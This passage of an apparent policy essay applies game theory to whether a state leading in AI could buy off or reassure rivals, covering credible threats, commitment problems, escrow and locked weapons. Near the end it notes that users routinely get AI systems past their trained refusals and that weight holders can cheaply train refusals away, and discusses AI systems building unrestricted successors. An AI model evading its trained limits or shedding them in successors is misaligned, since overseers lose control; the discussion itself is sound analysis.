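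The general result is that a threat stays credible when an offer is expected if the punishment leaves the offender worse off than under the original arrangement, however cleverly the offender responds, and leaves the punisher at least as well off. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of this result and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

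This allows more cooperation when one side can easily hurt the other without hurting itself. Farrell and Maskin apply their result to pairs of firms that secretly agree to share a monopoly's profits. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the agreement can hold as long as each gets more than a ninth of the profit. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third, because a firm that cuts its price to punish a cheat can always be undercut in turn, which makes it hard to profit from the punishment. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they make the same choice, no useful threat survives.

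The rival in the worked example ends up 15 better off by punishing than by giving in, so it would have no reason to forgive if it could only punish or forgive. But a leader with money can avoid punishment by offering the rival more than 15. Players in Farrell and Maskin's games don't have this option, because they can only choose among the moves of the game. When payments are possible, a deal can leave both sides better off than punishment would, as long as the leader would lose more from the punishment than the rival would gain.

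The safest threat is therefore one that transfers wealth from the leader to the rival without destroying any. Suppose the rival could seize property worth 120 at no cost to itself. It would accept no less than 120 to leave the property alone, so the leader would have no reason to make an offer. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) describes a similar difference between the penalties that cartels use. A price war is costly for every member, so members are tempted to ignore a violation, but the violator's competitors gain from a fine and will want to collect it.

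A firm pays a fine only if refusing would bring something worse, and the members might renegotiate that worse punishment too. Seizing a leader's property abroad avoids this problem because it doesn't require the leader's cooperation, but the rival can take only what is within its reach. If a rival could collect 60 this way, the price would be at least 60, but the threat of seizure would still not deter the bid.

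These results also depend on the two sides meeting again. A guilty player accepts its punishment to regain a relationship it values. But a leader with a decisive advantage may no longer need its rival's cooperation, and the rival may have only one chance to punish it. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for three or more players, since some players could secretly make a deal with each other.

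A costly punishment could survive if a social norm supports the original plan. Peter DeMarzo assumed such a norm in 1988, with any player able to insist on returning to the plan at any time. For a class of two-player games, he found that patient players could then sustain any outcome that left each of them better off than the worst the other could impose. A government that had promised its citizens for years that it would retaliate might be in this position, if those citizens would remove it from power for taking the money instead.

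### How a rival might refuse in advance

A rival that expects an offer could try to bind itself in advance so that it cannot accept. Whether it should depends on the offer it expects. In the worked example, a rival that could bind itself perfectly would deter the bid and stay at 0. If it expected an offer of only 15, it would finish at -15 without binding itself, so binding itself is worth 15. But if it expected the midpoint offer, binding itself would mean giving up a gain of 37.5. A rival that bargains well would therefore rather stay able to accept an offer.

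#### Automatic retaliation

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can strengthen its position by visibly giving up its freedom to choose. The extreme case is a machine that retaliates without human approval. It would retaliate whatever the leader offered, even if retaliation had become pointless.

The Soviet Union built something close to this. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair revealed the first details in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Soviet engineers designed the system in the 1970s so that a sudden attack could not paralyse the country's arsenal. If an attack killed or cut off the top commanders, it could automatically launch thousands of warheads. In November 1984 the Soviets tested the system by firing two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence watched the launches and saw nothing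 remarkable.

*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a Soviet system code-named Perimeter. When Soviet leaders detected what might be incoming missiles, they activated the system and released part of the codes needed for a launch. A computer then waited for evidence of an attack. Smith compares Perimeter to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr Strangelove*, whose sensors measure heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity.

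But people still had to turn Perimeter on. According to a Wired article quoted in The National Interest's *Dead Hand*, it lay partly dormant until a high official activated it in a crisis. A leader that wanted to buy off a rival with such a system could offer it benefits for leaving the system off. The rival could remove that option by leaving the system on permanently, but this would increase the risk of firing by mistake. If the rival would lose 1,000 in an accidental war and the device saves it 15, the device is not worth having once the chance of an accident is above 1.5 per cent.

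An AI breakthrough is also much harder for a machine to detect than a nuclear explosion. Better algorithms produce no heat or ground shock, so sensors could miss them, just as Arnold warns that governments could. A rival could set the machine to respond to something easier to detect, such as an attack on the rival's own command posts. But then, as under Mazarr's proposal, a leader that attacked nobody would face no retaliation.

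A secret machine cannot deter a foreign government, and the public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, so it may have had another purpose. Two Russians familiar with the system, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told Wired that it was there to restrain the Soviets' own leaders, in interviews quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A commander who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a false alarm and had less reason to launch first. Similarly, a rival that was sure it could still punish the leader in AI after a breakthrough, and that nobody would bargain the punishment away, might have less reason to carry out the preventive attacks on data centres discussed earlier.

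#### Reputation

A state might refuse a good offer to show others that nobody can buy it off. Selten's chain-store paradox, published in 1978, raises a difficulty with this strategy. A chain has shops in twenty towns and faces a possible competitor in each town, one after another. Fighting the first few seems a sensible way to frighten away the rest, but backward induction implies that the chain never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share the market. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that fighting it cannot affect what happens in the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Selten thought the logic was right but did not expect a real manager to follow it.

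David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in 1982, in which competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would show everyone that it is ordinary. Competitors stay away until near the end, when too few towns remain for fighting to be worthwhile.

A bid for dominance looks more like the last town than the first, because if it succeeds there may be no later bids to deter. Suppose the rival gains 35 from punishing, and 20 of that comes from its reputation with other states. If the leader's victory makes that reputation worthless, the rival gains only 15 from punishing, which is less than it loses. The threat would then be empty, and the leader would not need to make an offer. A rival that still had to deal with hostile neighbours would have more reason to protect its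 reputation.

With only one bid, a little doubt does not go far. Suppose that the leader would offer 15 but thinks that the rival may be a kind of state that no payment would satisfy. If the chance of this is q, the leader expects to end up with

85(1 − q) − 20q

This is positive unless q is above about 81 per cent. A leader that expected to pay the midpoint price would still bid unless q was above about 62 per cent. A small chance that the chain is an irrational fighter is enough because the chain has many opportunities to maintain doubt about whether it is rational. But a state that faces only one bid has to persuade the leader beforehand that it probably cannot be bought.

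The leader still makes an offer when it is unsure what the rival will accept, but the uncertainty can lead it to offer more. Suppose the rival is equally likely to accept 15 or to hold out for 60. If the leader offers 15, it can expect to end up with 32.5 on average, since the rival will punish it half the time. If it offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. It therefore offers 60, and a rival that would have settled for 15 gains an extra 45 by seeming vengeful.

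#### Laws against making a deal

A government could also make acceptance illegal. Italy tried something comparable with ransom payments. Between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, Italian gangs kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom. A law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family and restricted insurance against kidnapping. Before then, officials could choose whether to freeze assets, according to *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012).

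The idea was that criminals would stop taking hostages if they knew families could not pay. Detotto and colleagues cite an estimate, from research on terrorist hostage-taking, that each concession leads to two or three more abductions.

Kidnappings did fall. Official figures in The Irish Times' *The ransom option* show 631 people kidnapped from 1969 to 1991, nearly 30 a year, and 38 in the next six years or so, about six a year. But the decline had begun long before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and only ten a year from 1985 to 1994. They treat the law as one influence among several, along with drug-trafficking profits, police behaviour and pressure on politicians to protect victims. The law may have helped to end the kidnappings, but these figures cannot show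 how much.

The law did not stop every payment. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They demanded 10 billion lire and got 5 billion. A rival government that banned deals with the leader would face the same temptation to make one secretly, and would have more at stake.

Some of the harm fell on innocent people. The father of Silvia Melis, a young woman kidnapped in Sardinia, complained to The Irish Times that the police watched him more closely than they did the kidnappers. The police filmed his movements, monitored his calls and kept a caravan outside his house. In *Ransom Kidnapping*, Detotto (2015) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings but could also affect how long they last and how many victims die.

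The evidence on length is fairly encouraging. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found significantly shorter kidnappings after the law made freezing compulsory. However, they excluded the 28 victims who died. If the law had led frustrated kidnappers to kill more hostages, this comparison would not show it.

The equivalent danger for a rival state is that the leader bids anyway. The leader may not have heard of the ban, may not believe it, or may have made its breakthrough by accident. If the ban works as intended, the rival has to carry out a punishment that both governments would give something up to avoid. In the worked example, they would lose 105 between them. With nuclear weapons, millions could die.

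A state would also find it harder than a family to commit to refusing payment. Italian families faced a law they could not change, and police and courts that could enforce it. A government that passes a law against accepting payment can usually repeal it, and no higher authority will stop it. It could slow repeal by writing the ban into the constitution, which might be enough if repeal took a year and the leader needed an answer within a month. It could also give control of retaliation to commanders who hate the leader, but this would be less reliable because the government could dismiss them or the leader could bribe them.

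Italy's law restricted the people who would pay, so its closest equivalent would be a law in the leader's own country against giving money or technology to adversaries. A rival's ban would instead restrict the state that gets paid. In the example, a leader that could not pay would be punished and finish at -20, so it would not bid. Politicians who pass such laws to look tough on a rival could therefore make that rival's threats more effective. American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips might have this effect if a president could not lift them quickly after a breakthrough.

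## What game theory says about believing the leader's promise

The worked example assumes the rival is certain that the leader will keep its promise. A real government would have doubts, and these could restore the deterrence that the expected offer had weakened.

### A state that cannot bind its later self

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a peaceful way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is that governments have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve. The rest is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it.

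Suppose a state is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. It would like to promise the neighbour moderate terms forever, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to agree. The neighbour foresees this and attacks while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

In Fearon's model, the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if the rising state isn't planning a conquest. He illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear may have made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World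 War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when a shift in power leads to war. Let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, and d the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. Fighting now is worth 40 per cent of the stakes to the rival. After the breakthrough, its chance of winning drops to 10 per cent. The leader could then expect 72 per cent from a war and would insist on at least that much in peace, leaving the rival no more than 28 per cent. The rival therefore attacks now. If the war would destroy more than about 29 per cent of the stakes, the rival would do better to wait. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more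 than that, so there is more reason to expect sabotage or limited strikes than an all-out war.

Powell writes that to avoid a war, the side that is about to grow stronger has to buy off an opponent that is only temporarily strong. It can credibly offer everything it has available now, plus whatever will remain later after it has kept as much as it could win by force. A leader heading for a decisive advantage could later win almost everything, so it can credibly offer almost nothing beyond what it can hand over today.

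The speed of the change matters too. Powell finds that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If AI progress came in many uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, each step might be small enough for the two governments to settle peacefully. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state that is close to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that others would attack before it got there.

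Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack early. In the AI case the declining state is the leader's rival, and the prospect of a buy-off makes it harder for the rival to bind itself, because it expects to take the leader's money instead of fighting.

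### What distrust does to the price

In the worked example, the rival wants at least 15 to stand down. Let q be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that the leader will pay once the rival has done so. A promise of P is then worth only qP to the rival, which accepts if

P ≥ 15/q

As in the report's first example, a 50 per cent chance that the promise is kept doubles what the leader has to promise, here to 30. At 25 per cent the leader has to promise 60, and at 15 per cent 100, which is everything it gains from the bid. Below 15 per cent, a leader that means to keep its word would lose by bidding, so the threat deters it again.

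Those are the smallest promises the rival would accept. If the two sides bargain as Nash predicted, with each valuing the promise by its own estimate, the leader promises 60 + 7.5/q. This reaches 100 when q falls to about 19 per cent, so deterrence returns a little sooner.

A leader that intends to cheat can promise 150 as easily as 15, since it won't pay either sum. The rival should therefore be more suspicious of large promises than of small ones. If the rival knows that the leader would lose reputation worth 40 by breaking a promise, it can believe any promise up to 40 and none above that.

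This limit on what the rival will believe can help the leader in bargaining. The rival gains nothing from a promise of 100 that it knows the leader would break, so it may as well settle for 40 or less, and the leader makes its bid expecting to keep at least 60. If the rival trusted the leader completely and bargained well, the leader might have to give up 100 or more, so in this example moderate distrust undermines deterrence more reliably than complete trust does. But if the limit were below 15, the leader could not promise enough to buy the rival off, and the threat would deter honest and dishonest leaders alike.

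Goods that the leader hands over first keep their full value to the rival, however little the rival trusts the leader. With q at 0.25, a leader that pays everything later has to promise 60. If it delivers 10 at once, it needs to promise only another 20, for a total of 30. If it delivers slightly more than 15 at once, the rival no longer has to believe any promise of payment, and the total falls back to just over 15.

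But the leader then has to trust the rival. A rival that has already received 15 ends up with -15 if it stands down and 0 if it keeps the money and punishes anyway. Like the medicines discussed earlier, the gift helps only if punishing would cut off its benefits, as it might with machines that need the leader's spare parts. The two sides could also trade in small steps, with one delivery for each group of missiles the rival dismantles. Neither would gain much by cheating at any one step, although the leader would have little reason to make the final delivery once the last missiles were gone.

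### A model of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which they call "trampling". In their model, the leader tries to avert a preventive attack by giving a security guarantee before the breakthrough, promising not to attack or overthrow a rival state. The leader pays the rival nothing. A buy-off would need a similar guarantee, though, because money is of little use to a government that the leader later overthrows.

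The game has two players, the leader and the rival, and runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader chooses a signal of size m, for example a public promise or a large expense.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, each side loses c and the game ends.
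4. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to trample the rival.

If the leader tramples the rival, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D from this, while a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader leaves the rival alone, both get 0. Patell and Guest use symbols, so the figures here are invented: 20 for c, 80 for V_B and 100 for V_D.

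#### Penalties for breaking a promise

Suppose the signal is a promise and m is what the leader would lose by breaking it. An aggressive leader gets V_D − m if it breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it. It therefore keeps the promise only if

V_D ≤ m

An aggressive leader still gains 40 by breaking its word if the penalty is 60, but gains nothing if the penalty is 100 or more. With the higher penalty, the rival has no reason to attack, even though it still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, since both kinds make the promise.

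Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would be enough to deter a country from breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a state with a decisive advantage, as Delaney also argues. Breaking the promise would still have drawbacks, such as having to rule as a tyrannical hegemon instead of leading by example, but Patell and Guest think these would probably be too small to deter it. A financial penalty might not deter it either, because a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

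They also see a danger in being able to make binding promises, because adversaries might press the United States for commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

#### Why an expensive gesture proves nothing

Suppose instead that the leader spends m at the start and can't get it back, whatever it does later. Economists call this a sunk cost. It often works as a signal because someone with good intentions will pay more than someone with bad ones.

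In this game, by contrast, an aggressive leader would spend more than a restrained one to avoid a war. A restrained leader would spend up to 20, the amount it would lose in the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and lets it gain 100 by trampling the rival. Any expense big enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader spend the money. The same goes for future costs that the leader must bear no matter how it behaves.

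The same reasoning applies to gifts. If the leader sends a rival a shipload of medicine, the rival benefits from the medicine but has no more reason than before to believe the leader's promise not to overthrow its government, because an aggressive leader would have sent the medicine too. Patell and Guest allow only that spending money might make a leader slightly more reluctant to break a promise, since voters may resent the wasted money as well as the broken promise.

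They find one case in which a promise does reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive government may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. It will refuse to make the promise if it considers this prospect at least as bad as a war now and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V_D + c, or 120 in the example. A government that makes the promise then shows that it is restrained. But this requires an even larger penalty than before, and an aggressive government willing to accept war rather than bind itself.

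#### Governments that change their minds

A restrained government may also become aggressive later, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it. Let p be the chance of this happening before the leader has its decisive advantage. A rival that attacks now loses c, and a rival that waits can expect to lose pV_B. It therefore holds back only if

p ≤ c/V_B

With c at 20 and V_B at 80, the limit is 25 per cent. If the chance of such a change were 7 per cent in each four-year presidential term, the cumulative chance would be just over 25 per cent by the end of the fourth term. The rival would accept a higher chance if war would do it more harm, so if c were 60 the limit would be 75 per cent.

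This limit applies when the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to make an aggressive government keep it. A penalty of 100 or more would also bind an aggressive government that succeeded a restrained one, as long as the value of dominance did not grow in the meantime.

Fear of such a change also raises the price of a buy-off, even if the leader pays immediately. Suppose that in the worked example the rival sees a chance p that the leader will later overthrow its government, and that this would cost it another 80 as well as everything it had received. The leader then has to pay at least

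(15 + 80p) / (1 − p)

At a chance of 25 per cent, this is about 47. It reaches 100 at a chance of about 47 per cent, and the leader then no longer gains by bidding.

### Why the leader stops paying

The most obvious penalty for breaking a promise is retaliation with the rival's own weapons. Suppose the leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise if the rival could not hit back. While the rival can do damage of 120, breaking the promise would leave the leader 20 worse off, so the leader keeps it without any other penalty. Once missile defences have cut that damage to 40, the leader would gain 60, so other penalties have to reach 60. When the rival can do no damage, they have to reach 100.

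Payments have the same weakness, as Stafford and Trager's argument against instalments implies: they enforce themselves only while the rival can still do harm.

This puts the two governments at odds over the terms of a deal. The leader is paying to remove a danger, so it would want the rival to disarm. But the rival needs its weapons to make sure the leader keeps paying. It would remember that Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons and Libya gave up a programme to build them, and that both were later attacked. If the rival keeps its weapons, it can rely on the deal for longer, but the leader then has less than the complete dominance it sought.

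The leader might also decide that fighting would cost less than continuing to pay. Powell describes a similar calculation as a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks because eliminating a threat costs less than defending against it for ever. If the leader discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, paying 5 a year for ever costs it about 100 in today's terms. Once it could disarm the rival by force for less than that, it would be tempted to do so.

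### Why elites gave away votes as well as money

Governments have faced this problem at home. During the nineteenth century, most Western societies extended the right to vote, which led to unprecedented redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the ruling elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution.

Paying the poor would have let the elites keep their power, but payments today did not ensure payments tomorrow. Once the threat of revolt passed, as such threats usually do, the rich could stop paying. Extending the vote worked as a commitment to redistribute because it changed who would decide on taxes and spending in later years.

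Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolution would be worth 30 to the poor, and the rich offer them 4 a year for 20 years, or 80 in total. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of four, they expect the rich to pay in only five of the 20 years, for a total of 20, so they revolt. With the vote, they can tax the rich every year, and even 2 a year gives them 40. If the poor could threaten revolt in three years out of four, they could expect 60 without the vote, and the offer of money would be enough to prevent a revolt.

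A rival facing an AI leader may be worse off than the poor in this example, because it may permanently lose its ability to punish. Powell treats the two situations as the same problem, in which a temporarily strong party can't rely on promises that come due after its strength has gone. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about the remedy, a leader may need to share power in a form that the rival can still use after its threat has faded.

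The comparison has limits. New voters could rely on officials to count their votes and on soldiers to obey the government they elected. A leader and its rival share no state, so the leader would have to share power that the rival can use on its own. Elites have also sometimes overturned democracy in a coup, and a leader with a decisive advantage might find it easier to take back what it had given.

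The closest precedent between states may be what diplomats called "compensation". In the old European balance of power, governments expected a state that gained territory to let others make matching gains, and sometimes it did. Fearon suggests this reduced the other states' incentive to start a preventive war. In his model, a rising state can even gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack.

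Giving away strength creates a new commitment problem, because the recipient can use it to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and this led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. A leader might refuse to share its best AI models with a rival for a similar reason.

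Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that makes this less discouraging. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, two states can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts the balance suddenly, as handing over a mountain pass might. By this logic, computing power may be easier to share than model weights, because a leader can share it a little at a time, while one copy of the weights could transfer much of the leader's advantage at once.

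A leader might still refuse to share power, even if sharing it would leave both states better off than a war, because the leader would lose control over how they divided the benefits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, draws from their work the lesson that those in power sometimes choose institutions that are inefficient for society as a whole.

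### Whether a promise can work when survival is at stake

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that a promise could be enough to secure cooperation. They argue that a commitment works if it changes a state's payoffs so much that cooperating is its best choice even if the other side doesn't cooperate. A public statement may do this when little is at stake, but they think no realistic commitment between states can do it when a state's survival is in question.

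They would rely on inspections to stop the race before anyone wins it. In their example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a state will hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above about 11 per cent, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be useful.

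Inspections work here because a state that catches the other cheating can start racing too. After a breakthrough, the rival might have no way to respond even if inspectors discovered that the leader was preparing to overthrow the rival's government. Katzke and Futerman thus offer a way to avoid needing a buy-off, and their doubts about commitments are a reason not to rely on one.

Patell and Guest partly agree. They expect that most of their proposals would not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it to trample them. But they think real governments will be less certain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it that way. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

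These doubts can make a large difference. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get one if so. Even if the rival is 80 per cent sure that the United States would then trample it, its overall chance of being trampled is 24 per cent, just under the 25 per cent limit in the earlier example. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of trampling was no more than 25 per cent.

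This is a good argument that reassurance could prevent an early attack. It is less helpful for a buy-off, because the leader makes its offer after the breakthrough has settled most of the rival's doubts about what is possible and who will get it. The rival's main remaining doubt is about the leader's intentions, and it is now far more suspicious of those than it was before.

Learning more about the leader's intentions might not calm the rival either. Powell recalls that in the 1930s British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and that Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and within months the two countries were at war.

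## Designs for binding the leader to its promise

Once the leader has a decisive advantage, ordinary pressure may no longer make it pay what it owes or leave its rival's government alone. Some designs would penalize the leader for breaking its promise, while others, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it unable to do so. The strongest designs restrict a state's freedom so much that Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

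### Payment up front and in phases

The simplest design is for the leader to deliver the promised benefits before the rival gives anything up. Cash needs little checking, but AI chips need a great deal, because a leader that designed them could hide circuits that spy on the user or shut the chip down. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of methods for finding such tampering, which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can repair a compromised chip after delivery.

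The two sides can also move in phases, taking reversible steps. A rival might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the payments stopped. This protects the rival only until the breakthrough, as does the laggard's threat to resume racing in Stafford and Trager's model.

Governments could pay in advance tomorrow, with no new technology, but a leader would need some other device to back a promise of non-interference.

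### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the leader's money or property and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. The penalty would apply even if American voters did not care about a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest find three faults in the idea.

#### When to return the deposit

If the custodian returns everything on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and attack the next day. The custodian could instead return everything some years after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. This would give the rival a period of relative safety to catch up or negotiate.

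Patell and Guest's more interesting answer is for the leader to deposit something it can use without getting it back. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and train and run its models on them remotely. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Kokotajlo's proposal for American data centres in Mongolia would set up a similar arrangement before anyone has a breakthrough.

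The rival would need to know that the chips were still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one way to check, in which trusted servers at known locations time a chip's replies. A fast reply means the chip is near the server. The method can reveal that somebody has moved the chips, but it cannot prevent the move.

#### How large the deposit must be

The deposit in escrow has to be worth more to the leader than breaking the promise. In the earlier examples, the leader saves 15 by not paying the rival, so a deposit slightly above 15 is enough to guarantee the payment. The leader would gain 100 by overthrowing the rival, so a deposit that protects the rival's government has to be much larger, at more than 100.

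Either deposit may become too small as AI makes the leader richer. If the gain from overthrowing the rival grew by a quarter each year, a deposit of 150 would be inadequate within two years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to stop a government that was ready to dominate the world.

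Chips kept abroad could also lose their value as hostages, because a leader with superintelligence could design better ones. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep sending its newest hardware abroad.

#### Whether the leader could take it back

The leader might recover the deposit by force. If its chance of doing so is r, a deposit of E protects the rival's government only if

(1 − r)E > 100

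If the chance of recovery, r, is 50 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 200, and if it is 90 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 1,000. The custodian could reduce r by preparing to destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But a state that could disable every enemy submarine at once could probably also seize a few warehouses before the custodian destroyed the assets.

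Data centres abroad and remote access are common in 2026, but there is almost no precedent for a great power putting down a deposit to guarantee its own good behaviour.

### Weapons that cannot strike first

In 1987 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that new technology could make possible "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. In Patell and Guest's version, a weapon could fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy attack. A leader whose whole arsenal worked this way could defend itself but could not start a war.

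A simpler design would be a missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace. Its computer would only have to establish where it was, which is much easier than establishing who had started a war. The leader would also give up less, because it could still use the missile elsewhere.

The rival would have to check four things:

- that each weapon really has the lock
- that nobody has tampered with it
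- that locked weapons make up enough of the leader's arsenal
- that the leader is not building unlocked replacements.

Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised launches. However, these locks restrain individual officers rather than the state, which keeps the codes.

The leader could try to escape its promise by faking an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. The rival might hide a real attack so that the leader's defences stayed locked. Each government would therefore have a reason to argue for a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool. The leader might also bring down a government through cyberattacks or propaganda, without firing a weapon.

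Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine drones that run on language models and refuse to take part in offensive operations. They call this one of their most speculative ideas and point out that it is unclear whether a strike on launchers in enemy territory counts as "defensive".

### Automatic loss of key assets

Patell and Guest consider a machine that would punish its owner, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system would have automatically punished an enemy. If the leader attacked first, the machine would lock or destroy something the leader needed, for example by cutting power to its most important military data centres.

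They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted by a deadline to keep them lifted. No government had to win a vote for punishment, but governments still had to enforce the sanctions, whereas cutting the power would not need anyone's help. A leader with a decisive advantage could also ignore sanctions.

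The designers would have to decide whether anyone could stop the machine. If the leader could, it would do so just before attacking, but if nobody could, a false alarm might be disastrous. Suppose that losing the data centres would cost the leader 100 and that the chance of a false alarm was 1 per cent a year. At the 5 per cent discount rate used earlier, this risk alone would cost the leader about 20 in present value, more than the lowest price at which it could buy off its rival.

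A rival might deliberately cause a false alarm by forging evidence of an attack in order to cripple the leader. Forging a signed message may be harder than jamming one, but Patell and Guest think that with radar or seismic sensors, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one. The leader could also secretly build a second set of data centres without the switch. Nobody has shown that such a system would work against a determined state, especially one that owns the building and the wiring.

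### Respect for sovereignty in AI specifications

AI developers write documents, often called model specifications, that set out how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, so that the leader's AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government.

This would require little of the leader, and developers could write the text now. They could also train their systems to follow it, for example by rewarding answers that human reviewers prefer. But such training often fails, and users regularly get systems to do what their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. The leader holds the weights, so the rival would have to keep checking every copy.

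Even a perfectly obedient system could do harm through ordinary research. An AI that refused to plan an invasion might still help invent a much cheaper missile interceptor, which could leave the rival unable to retaliate. But forbidding all research with possible military uses would deprive the leader of much of the science it wanted AI for.

A government could add legal obstacles, such as public notice before anyone removes the sovereignty rule, or a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of such a requirement would matter. A 2014 bill, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, but Patell and Guest observe that an AI-enabled strike might involve no human soldiers and end sooner. Legal obstacles like these would mainly make breaking the promise more embarrassing.

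### The succession problem

AI systems already help build their successors, so a leader could keep its promise about one system while using it to develop another, unrestricted one. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem.

One proposed solution is a rule that each AI system would help build its successor only if the successor had the same restrictions, including this rule. If this worked every time, the first promise would bind every later generation.

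Even a small risk of failure would compound over generations, though. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. At 99 per cent, it would have about a 90 per cent chance. Ten generations might not take long when AI systems do most of the research. The leader's engineers could also build an unrestricted successor without using a restricted system.

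Safety researchers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a rule that nobody can remove would make this harder. A government could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

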